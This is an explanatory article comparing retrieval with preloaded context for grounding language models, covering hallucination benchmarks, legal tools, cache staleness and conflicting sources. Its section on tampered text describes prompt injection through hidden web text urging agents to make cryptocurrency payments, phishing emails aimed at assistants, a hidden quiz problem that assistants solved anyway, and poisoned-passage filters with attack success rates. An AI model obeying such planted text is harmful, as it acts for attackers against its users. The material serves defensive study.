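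| | Contains something false | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 5 passages | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 25 passages | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

RAG-Token is one of the two methods from the 2020 paper. Fusion-in-Decoder processes each passage separately, then lets the model attend to all of them while it writes.

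In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it got his nationality right and gave his birth year as 1977. This is the clearest case of grounding supplying missing knowledge, as we'd expect when a model with only 400 million parameters discusses unfamiliar topics.

The rows with 25 passages fit the account less well. The extra passages more than doubled the share of Fusion-in-Decoder's replies that contained something false. With about 100 replies in each group, that increase is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller rise for RAG-Token easily could be. Shuster and colleagues also found that RAG-Token, which blends passages word by word, hallucinated more than the method that draws each reply from one passage at a time.

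### Models from 2025, with and without web search

Current models store far more knowledge than BART did, so search has less to add. In another of the FACTS tests, models answered 1,884 questions using the same web search engine. Some questions take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

The table compares these results with those for questions the models answered from memory. Cheng and colleagues report correct answers and abstentions, and the "wrong" columns contain the rest, which may include a few answers that the grader couldn't classify.

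| | From memory: correct | From memory: wrong | With search: correct | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |

All 15 models on the leaderboard gave fewer wrong answers with search, and the differences between models shrank. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave two and a half times as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro, but with search it gave slightly fewer. This is consistent with search making up for missing knowledge.

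The two columns cover different questions, so the differences between them don't cleanly measure the effect of search. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can be compared on the same questions. Cheng and colleagues removed every question it had answered correctly without search, so its score without search was zero by design. With search, it got 60.0% right, abstained on 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong. It had rarely abstained on the memory questions, so most of its failures without search were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions. Search therefore seems to have removed the large majority of its wrong answers, although a second attempt alone would have produced some of the improvement.

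Search helped much less on a harder group of questions about obscure subjects, in which a description replaced the main name. A question about John Lennon, for example, would refer to "Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. A system has to work out who the description refers to before it can search for the answer, and these models evidently often failed to.

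### Errors that remained in legal research tools

Among companies that sell legal research software, Casetext once advertised retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis offered "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such promises in spring 2024 on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters.

The team compiled 202 questions, 40 of them copied from existing sets, and registered the list before the test so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools had failed. The questions included bar exam questions, questions about recent changes in the law and questions with a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Second opinions on 48 of the answers matched the original grades 85% of the time.

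They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement, or if it is true but cites a source that doesn't support it. A response is incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or gives a correct answer without citations.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | About 18% |
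| *Causes of the hallucinations* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

(An answer can have several causes, so the last four rows don't add up to 100%.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI seem about equally reliable if we count hallucinations as a share of all questions. But Practical Law rarely gave a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

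All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the team instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which left it less free to abstain than a lawyer's chatbot normally would be.

The causes of the errors are more useful to know than the totals. Lexis was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, and retrieved a text about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. Westlaw more often found a good source and misstated it. One answer claimed that a court had recognized users' property rights in a video game, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant company. Another gave the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided about repaying a fraudulent loan. Supplying more text wouldn't prevent mistakes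 like these, because the model already had the relevant text.

The study also shows how a narrow definition of hallucination can hide errors. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis named a real case by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that its link led to a real document.

These products have changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. The questions were also deliberately hard. The rates are therefore weak evidence about legal tools in late 2026, but they refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination by the time of the test.

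### When the passages are incomplete

Magesh and colleagues couldn't see exactly which text the models had received, so they could only infer why each tool went wrong. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) controlled the text themselves to separate two kinds of failure that an overall error rate combines. In one, the passages don't contain enough information, and in the other, they do but the model misuses them.

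By their definition, a context is sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so software can judge a context before anyone knows the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

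The researchers used three sets of questions. One covered current events, one covered Wikipedia articles, and one required linking two to four facts. In the last set, more than half of the questions came with insufficient context. A language model labeled each response as correct, abstained or hallucinated, so "hallucinated" here means that the answer was wrong, whether or not the passages supported it.

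The passages raised the number of correct answers but made models much less willing to abstain:

| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop is welcome, since a model should answer once it has the evidence. But when the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes a model more confident. The size of Gemini's drop may partly reflect the prompt, because a model that refuses every question when given no passages probably isn't judging whether it knows each answer.

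Grounding removes one cause of error, but the supplied text can also create errors by prompting a model to answer when it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know. Dai and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment with irrelevant passages, where a small model did worse with only misleading text than with none.

Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Small models did this often. Larger models did it less, but when they didn't answer correctly, they were still more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain.

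The best models answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or it combined a fact from the passages with one it had learned. These answers aren't hallucinations by Joren's definition, but a grader who checked faithfulness would mark many of them as hallucinations because the supplied text doesn't support them.

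A system that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would therefore lose all those correct answers. The team instead had the system abstain when the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence together predicted an error. At a given rate of abstention, this raised the share of answers that were correct by 2 to 10%, though on one set of questions the label added nothing for the small model Gemma. Training models on examples that said "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

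A sufficiency check wouldn't catch a missing exception for part-time staff, because the five-day limit alone counts as sufficient context by this definition.

### Answers that go beyond the document

A model can also add information that isn't in the source when the whole source is in its context. FACTS Grounding measures this by giving models a document of up to 32,000 tokens, instructions to use only that document, and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary of a medical study's results. The benchmark has 1,719 of these tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of benchmarks. FACTS Grounding is in effect a test of preloading, since no search takes place.

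Two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge every answer. An answer passes only if the document supports all of its claims. Answers too vague to be useful also fail, because otherwise a model could score well by writing that the Great Depression "had many causes".

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. There are three reasons not to read a score of 70% as a hallucination rate of 30%, even though these scores seem alarmingly low for such a simple task.

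One is that a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If an answer makes $m$ claims and each has an independent chance $p$ of being supported, it passes with probability $p^m$. An answer with 20 claims passes 70% of the time if

$$p = 0.7^{1/20} \approx 0.982$$

so fewer than 2% of the individual claims need to be unsupported. The scores also include answers that failed for vagueness, which have nothing to do with hallucination.

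The other reason is that the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers. The reported precision and recall imply that the raters found 252 answers fully supported and 68 not. GPT-5 passed about 22 of the 68 unsupported answers and rejected about 69 of the supported ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and rejected 42. The raters accepted 79% of the answers, while the two judges accepted 70% on average. If the judges are as strict with other answers, the leaderboard makes models look less faithful than they are.

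A change of judges probably also explains why the top score has fallen. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version of the test with 83.6%, and the second version uses the same tasks.

Knowing more evidently doesn't make a model more faithful to a document, and it may give the model more to add. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and with search, but about five points worse at keeping to a document. OpenAI's o3 recalled more facts than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%) but scored barely half as high on grounding. These results support the idea that missing knowledge and careless use of a source are separate causes of error, and that supplying documents removes only the first.

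### Assistants answering questions about the news

In the largest test by human graders, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

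The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the most common kind, found in 31%, was a missing, misleading or incorrect source. EBU (2025) counts major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. The 20% figure is the closest to a hallucination rate in the sense of false statements. The 45% includes faults that wouldn't count as hallucination in either sense.

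Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, if each assistant gave the same number of answers. The journalists tested the consumer version of Gemini, whose model family led Google's own tests of factual accuracy a few weeks later. Google's tests checked different things than the journalists did, and an assistant's search and citation software may matter as much as the model behind it.

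The study didn't test the assistants without search, so it can't show whether search made them more accurate. A model without sources could hardly have done better on questions about current news. But the results show that a model with access to the original reporting can still get one answer in five badly wrong. The EBU says the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies aren't directly comparable.

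### Retrieval or preloading

The legal tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of questions with retrieval, and the models failed about 30% of FACTS Grounding tasks with a preloaded document. These rates can't be meaningfully compared because the questions, models and definitions all differ. A fair test has to keep the model and the questions the same and change only how the text reaches the model.

Most direct comparisons of retrieval and preloaded context score only correct answers, so they treat a refusal and a false statement as equally bad. Shuster and colleagues found that the same model made more false statements with 25 passages than with five, but they compared two amounts of retrieval, using a model from 2019. On LaRA's unanswerable questions, every model was better at abstaining with a few retrieved chunks than with 128,000 tokens of full text. On answerable questions, however, the models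 that Banerjee and colleagues tested refused too often with retrieval.

We can work out how these two effects trade off. Let $u$ be the share of questions that the documents can't answer, $f$ the share of those that the model answers anyway, and $w$ the share of answerable questions that it answers wrongly. The share of all questions that get a false or unsupported answer is then

$$F = (1-u)\,w + u f$$

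On LaRA, GPT-4o's $f$ was 44% with the full text and 33% with retrieval. If a quarter of all questions are unanswerable, retrieval has the lower $F$ unless its $w$ is at least 3.7 points higher than the full text's. GPT-4o's accuracy on the answerable questions was 12.8 points lower with retrieval. Retrieval would therefore produce fewer hallucinations overall only if less than about 29% of those extra failures were wrong answers and the rest were refusals.

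LaRA's published averages don't show which it was. In Li and colleagues' comparison on 12 other question sets, failures with retrieval were typically refusals, while failures with the full text were more often misreadings. That suggests retrieval can reduce false answers even when it also reduces correct ones, so an operator who would much rather have no answer than a false one has some reason to prefer it.

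This advantage disappears when the retrieved chunks look complete but aren't, as when they contain a rule without its exception.

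## What happens when sources change, conflict or are tampered with

Most tests of retrieval and preloading use a fixed collection of documents that somebody has checked. In daily use, people revise documents, leave old versions on the server, and sometimes add text meant to mislead.

### Updating an index and updating a cache

Suppose a company changes its handbook to cut the limit on unused leave from five days to three. A retrieval system has to compute a new embedding for the chunk that contains the rule, or for two chunks if the rule falls where they overlap, and delete the old embeddings.

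With some design choices, a small edit means recomputing many embeddings. If the software cuts the text every 300 tokens, an extra sentence on page 3 moves every later boundary, so nearly all the chunks change. Cutting at headings avoids this. If the software adds the handbook's title to every chunk, changing "2026" to "2027" in the title means recomputing all 200 embeddings.

When a source changes, deleting the old chunk matters as much as adding the new one. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (Mao, Mackey and Lin, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which outdated passages lowered accuracy even when current ones were available.

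When a preloaded handbook is edited, the model has to repeat prefill from the edit onward (*LazyAttention*, 2026). That is about 59,000 of the handbook's 60,000 tokens for an edit on page 3, but only about 400 for one on the last page.

Text that changes often should therefore go near the end. Suppose sections A and B are next to each other, have lengths $L_A$ and $L_B$, and change $r_A$ and $r_B$ times a year. If A comes first, every change to A also forces the model to process B again, which adds $r_A L_B$ tokens a year. If B comes first, the extra is $r_B L_A$. A should come first when

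$$\frac{r_A}{L_A} < \frac{r_B}{L_B}$$

For example, 2,000 tokens of the handbook might be office notices that change every working day. These changes would make the model process 15 million tokens a year if the notices were at the front, and half a million if they were at the end. The order matters less on a hosted service where the cache expires overnight, since the operator has to pay for a new cache each morning anyway.

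### Repairing a stale cache

An operator might try to save time by recomputing the cache only for the edited words. Mao and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using cached texts of about 5,000 tokens. Some questions asked for the edited words themselves, while others depended on them indirectly. For example, if an edit to a handbook moved technicians from grade A to grade B, the amount of leave they get could change even though the table of leave by grade stayed the same.

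Without repairs to the cache, the two models in this part of the test failed on at least 98.8% of the questions affected by the edit. Recomputing the edited words fixed the answers to direct questions. For indirect questions, the team also recomputed 32 other tokens and compared ways of choosing them. The models gave the new answer 95 to 100% of the time when these were the 32 tokens immediately after the edit, but at most 3% of the time when they were the tokens that got the most attention from the question or those whose keys and values differed most.

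This happens because a recomputed token attends to the tokens before it. If those still reflect the old text, its new keys and values will too. Recomputing an unbroken stretch of tokens after the edit updates them in order, but the tokens beyond that stretch still reflect the old text. When the team moved the table 250 tokens further down, the success rate fell to 4% or less. *SAFE-KV* (2026) addresses a similar problem in caches made from separately processed documents by recomputing everything from a chosen document onward.

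For a text of 8,192 tokens, the short repair took about 40 to 45 milliseconds, compared with 800 to 880 for a full prefill. The saving could matter for an agent whose notes change every few seconds. For a handbook that changes once a month, a full prefill of perhaps five seconds is worth the wait because it ensures that nothing stale remains. The test covered only single edits that left the length of the text unchanged.

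### Reusing a finished answer

Some systems go further and store whole answers, which they return when somebody asks a similar question. This skips the model entirely, but the stored answer may no longer be right. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes retrieving fresh chunks for every question and reusing an old answer only if it passes four checks:

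- The new question's embedding is close to the old question's.
- The old and new sets of chunks overlap enough. If each set has five chunks and they share four, the overlap is four out of six, or 0.67.
- The chunks that appear in both sets have the same version.
- At least 60% of the words in the stored answer appear in the new chunks, leaving out common words and any shorter than three characters.

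If a check fails, the model writes a new answer. Shah used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 questions per test to compare this method with a simple cache that checks only whether the questions are similar. HotpotQA has separate questions, while mtRAG has conversations. In one test, the software changed numbers in the source documents after storing the answers. In the table, "Wrong" is the share of all questions that received a wrong reused answer.

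| | Simple cache: reused | Simple cache: wrong | Four checks: reused | Four checks: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same question again | 41% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, question reworded | 40% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, source changed | 62% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| mtRAG, same question again | 29% | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| mtRAG, question reworded | 30% | 26% | 12% | 7% |
| mtRAG, source changed | 56% | 52% | 2% | 1.5% |

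The checks avoided reusing wrong answers mainly by rejecting nearly every cached answer. On mtRAG, most of the answers they accepted were still wrong, which Shah attributes to follow-up questions whose meaning depends on the conversation. The checks also saved almost no time. The median HotpotQA answer took 1.05 seconds with them, 1.09 seconds with no answer cache and 0.56 seconds with the simple cache.

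Shah's measure also makes the checks look more effective than they are, because it counts only reused answers. A system that always writes new answers scores zero by definition, even if those answers are wrong. When a question is repeated and the documents haven't changed, a wrong stored answer is probably the model's original mistake, and writing a new answer may repeat it. The rows with changed sources are a better test of staleness.

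In an ablation, removing the word check raised the share of wrong reused answers by about 12 percentage points on both sets, while removing the version or overlap check made almost no difference. I would still keep the version check, because the word check ignores short words and would miss a handbook change from "5 days" to "3 days".

If only the handbook chunk on leave has changed, a retrieval system can keep its stored answers about parking, because they were drawn from other chunks. When the whole handbook is preloaded, every answer has the full text as its source, so the cautious rule is to discard all stored answers after any edit.

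### When a document contradicts what the model learned

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict. The supplied text can contradict the model's parametric knowledge, two supplied texts can contradict each other, or the parametric knowledge can itself be inconsistent, so that the model's answer depends on the wording of the question.

Early tests of the first kind gave conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in a 2021 study but followed it about 96% of the time in a later one. The 2021 study used existing passages with names swapped, which left them inconsistent, while the later study used fluent passages written for the purpose.

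Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 factual questions, each with a one-sentence document stating a wrong answer, such as a false name for a film's director. In a second run, the models answered from memory before seeing the document. In a third run, with 100 questions, the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

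| | Sentence shown with the question | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. Models kept their own answers more often on well-known facts. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most popular ones.

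The models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had no correct answer for a document to override. Even so, the first column indicates that a new rule in an operator's handbook will nearly always override whatever the model remembers. This is useful when the handbook has just changed, but harmful if the handbook is wrong.

Telling a model to check documents against its own knowledge would help with some false statements, but it would also make the model less likely to accept true updates. It wouldn't help with a private leave policy, because the model has no knowledge of the policy. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that the effect of a conflict between the two sources depends on whether the task calls for the document, the model's knowledge or both.

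### When two documents disagree

Models are much worse at detecting conflicts between their sources. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, inserted two sentences into a set of real news articles. Each sentence gave a different name for, say, the editor of an invented newspaper. They asked 12 models who the editor was. With about 1,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in each of the 2,400 trials. With about 25,000 words, it gave both names 13 times.

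The prompt had asked for "only the full name", which discourages a model from mentioning a conflict. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 trials (37%) when the text was 1,000 words long. GPT-5 nano did so in 367 trials with 1,000 words and in only 12 with 25,000. So at least for the small model, a conflict was much easier to miss in a long text. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might help. In earlier work they cite, top models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when prompted to look for them.

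Retrieval may make conflicts between sources easier to detect. If the search returns both the old and new rules on unused leave, they are close together in a short prompt. But the search may return only the old rule, so the model can't detect the conflict, whereas a preloaded collection is certain to contain both.

The model's choice between two sources can also depend on factors unrelated to which is right. Most models in the study were less likely to use a name if the sentence giving it was in Russian, and they tended to favour sentences in the language of the question.

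In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers by giving models web passages that disagreed on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Software then split each answer into claims and compared every claim with every passage. For GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-32B, between 51% and 54% of claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Prompts that asked for balance changed this share by at most about two percentage points.

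Contested opinions are an extreme case, and a handbook should have few of them. Most of its conflicts come from old editions, which an operator can remove or label with dates. A date label helps only if it reaches the model, so a retrieval system has to keep the date with each chunk.

### How tampered text gets in

An outsider who gets text into a document collection can plant false claims, which the model will usually repeat, or instructions, which it may carry out. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) writes that a model receives its developer's instructions and the documents as one sequence of tokens, with nothing in the sequence that reliably separates them.

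Anyone can publish a page on the open web, and a search may retrieve it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A curated collection is harder for attackers to reach, but it is rarely closed to them, because companies index supplier documents, shared wikis and email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails found by the security company Barracuda that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An assistant that searches an employee's mailbox could retrieve such an email.

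Human reviewers can miss text hidden in a document. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude and Codex prepared answer sheets for an algebra quiz. One version of the file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but available to software that extracted the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. Reviewers should therefore read the extracted text, because that is what the model receives.

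A bad document can affect more answers when it is preloaded, because it is in the prompt for every question. With retrieval, it can affect only the answers to questions that bring it up, though an attacker can write it to match the questions that matter. But a collection small enough to preload is also small enough for someone to read and check for bad documents.

Removing a bad document takes more care with a preloaded cache, because the document may have affected the keys and values of all the text after it, so the operator has to recompute those too. A retrieval system can delete the document's chunks immediately, but it must also delete any stored answers that relied on them.

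### What defences achieve

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, propose a filter for false passages that repeat the same claim. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, groups the ones with similar embeddings, and removes the most suspicious group of three or more. If a group has $n$ passages, $\mu$ is their average embedding, $\sigma$ is their average distance from $\mu$, and $q$ is the question's embedding, the score is

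$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{\cos(q,\mu)\,\log(n+1)}{\sigma}$$

A large, tight group that closely matches the question gets the highest score. The team planted five false passages for each question in three question sets. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 23–40% of questions without the filter and 0–8% with it. For Llama 2 13B, a much older model, the filter cut the rate from 77–87% to 2–8%.

The filter did worse against an attacker who knew how it worked. Llama gave the false answer 23% of the time, and its accuracy was 64%. The filter can also wrongly flag true passages that agree with each other. When several true passages made the same point in different words, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 90% on ordinary clean passages. Because the filter looks for groups of three or more, it can't catch a single false page.

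The filter could also go wrong on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 handbooks. It drops near-copies and keeps whichever ranked higher in the search, which may not be the current edition.

How often hidden instructions succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

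Newer models probably resist such attacks better. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark, but that doesn't make it immune. An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. For example, a chatbot that can only answer questions about employee leave can't send money, though it might still give a wrong answer.

### Restricting a shared cache

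Traces of earlier text also make a shared cache hard to restrict by user. Suppose the preloaded text includes managers' salaries on page 40. The software could stop the model from attending to page 40 when an ordinary employee asks a question. But the salaries could still leak, because the keys and values for pages 41 to 150 may already carry information from page 40. I know of no test of how much would leak.

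If permissions are nested, an operator can put the text that everyone may read first and the restricted text last. Ordinary employees then use the first part of the cache and managers use all of it. This doesn't work when permissions overlap, as when one person may see salaries but not medical records and another the reverse. With $g$ restricted documents that the company can grant separately, there are up to

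$$2^g$$

different combinations, or 1,024 for ten documents. Few companies would use all of them, but each one in use may need its own cache, whereas a retrieval system only has to filter its chunks.

Stored answers also need a permission check, because none of Shah's four checks depends on who is using the system. If an answer stored for a manager drew on one restricted chunk and four public ones, an employee's search might return enough of the same public chunks for that answer to pass the checks.

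### What passages and citations prove

For each question, Shah's system records which documents and chunks it retrieved, their versions, their scores and a hash, a short code that changes if the text does. An auditor can use this record months later to establish exactly what text the search returned. If the system shortens the passages before sending them to the model, as Shah's does, the auditor also needs the final prompt. A preloaded system can provide the same evidence with one version number for the whole handbook, but that number doesn't help the auditor narrow down which page mattered.

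Neither record proves that the answer came from the text. In Jeripity Venkata's third run, Claude always had the document in its prompt but gave the document's answer in only 7.6% of cases. When a document and the model's memory agree, it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

A citation lets a reader check whether the cited passage supports the answer, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that passage. Citations can also be incomplete. Banerjee and colleagues found that models failed to cite lines that their answers needed. Even when the cited passage supports the answer, another source may contradict it. Liu and colleagues point out that common measures of faithfulness count a claim as supported if any one document backs it, even when another contradicts it.

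A stronger test is to change the passage and ask again, much as the 2020 researchers did when they swapped one Wikipedia index for another. If the handbook's "three days" becomes "four days" in a test copy and the answer changes to match, the answer depends on that sentence. If the answer stays at three, the model got it from somewhere else, such as another page or its training. This takes one more short prompt with retrieved chunks, but with a preloaded handbook the operator has to recompute the cache from the changed sentence onward for each sentence tested.
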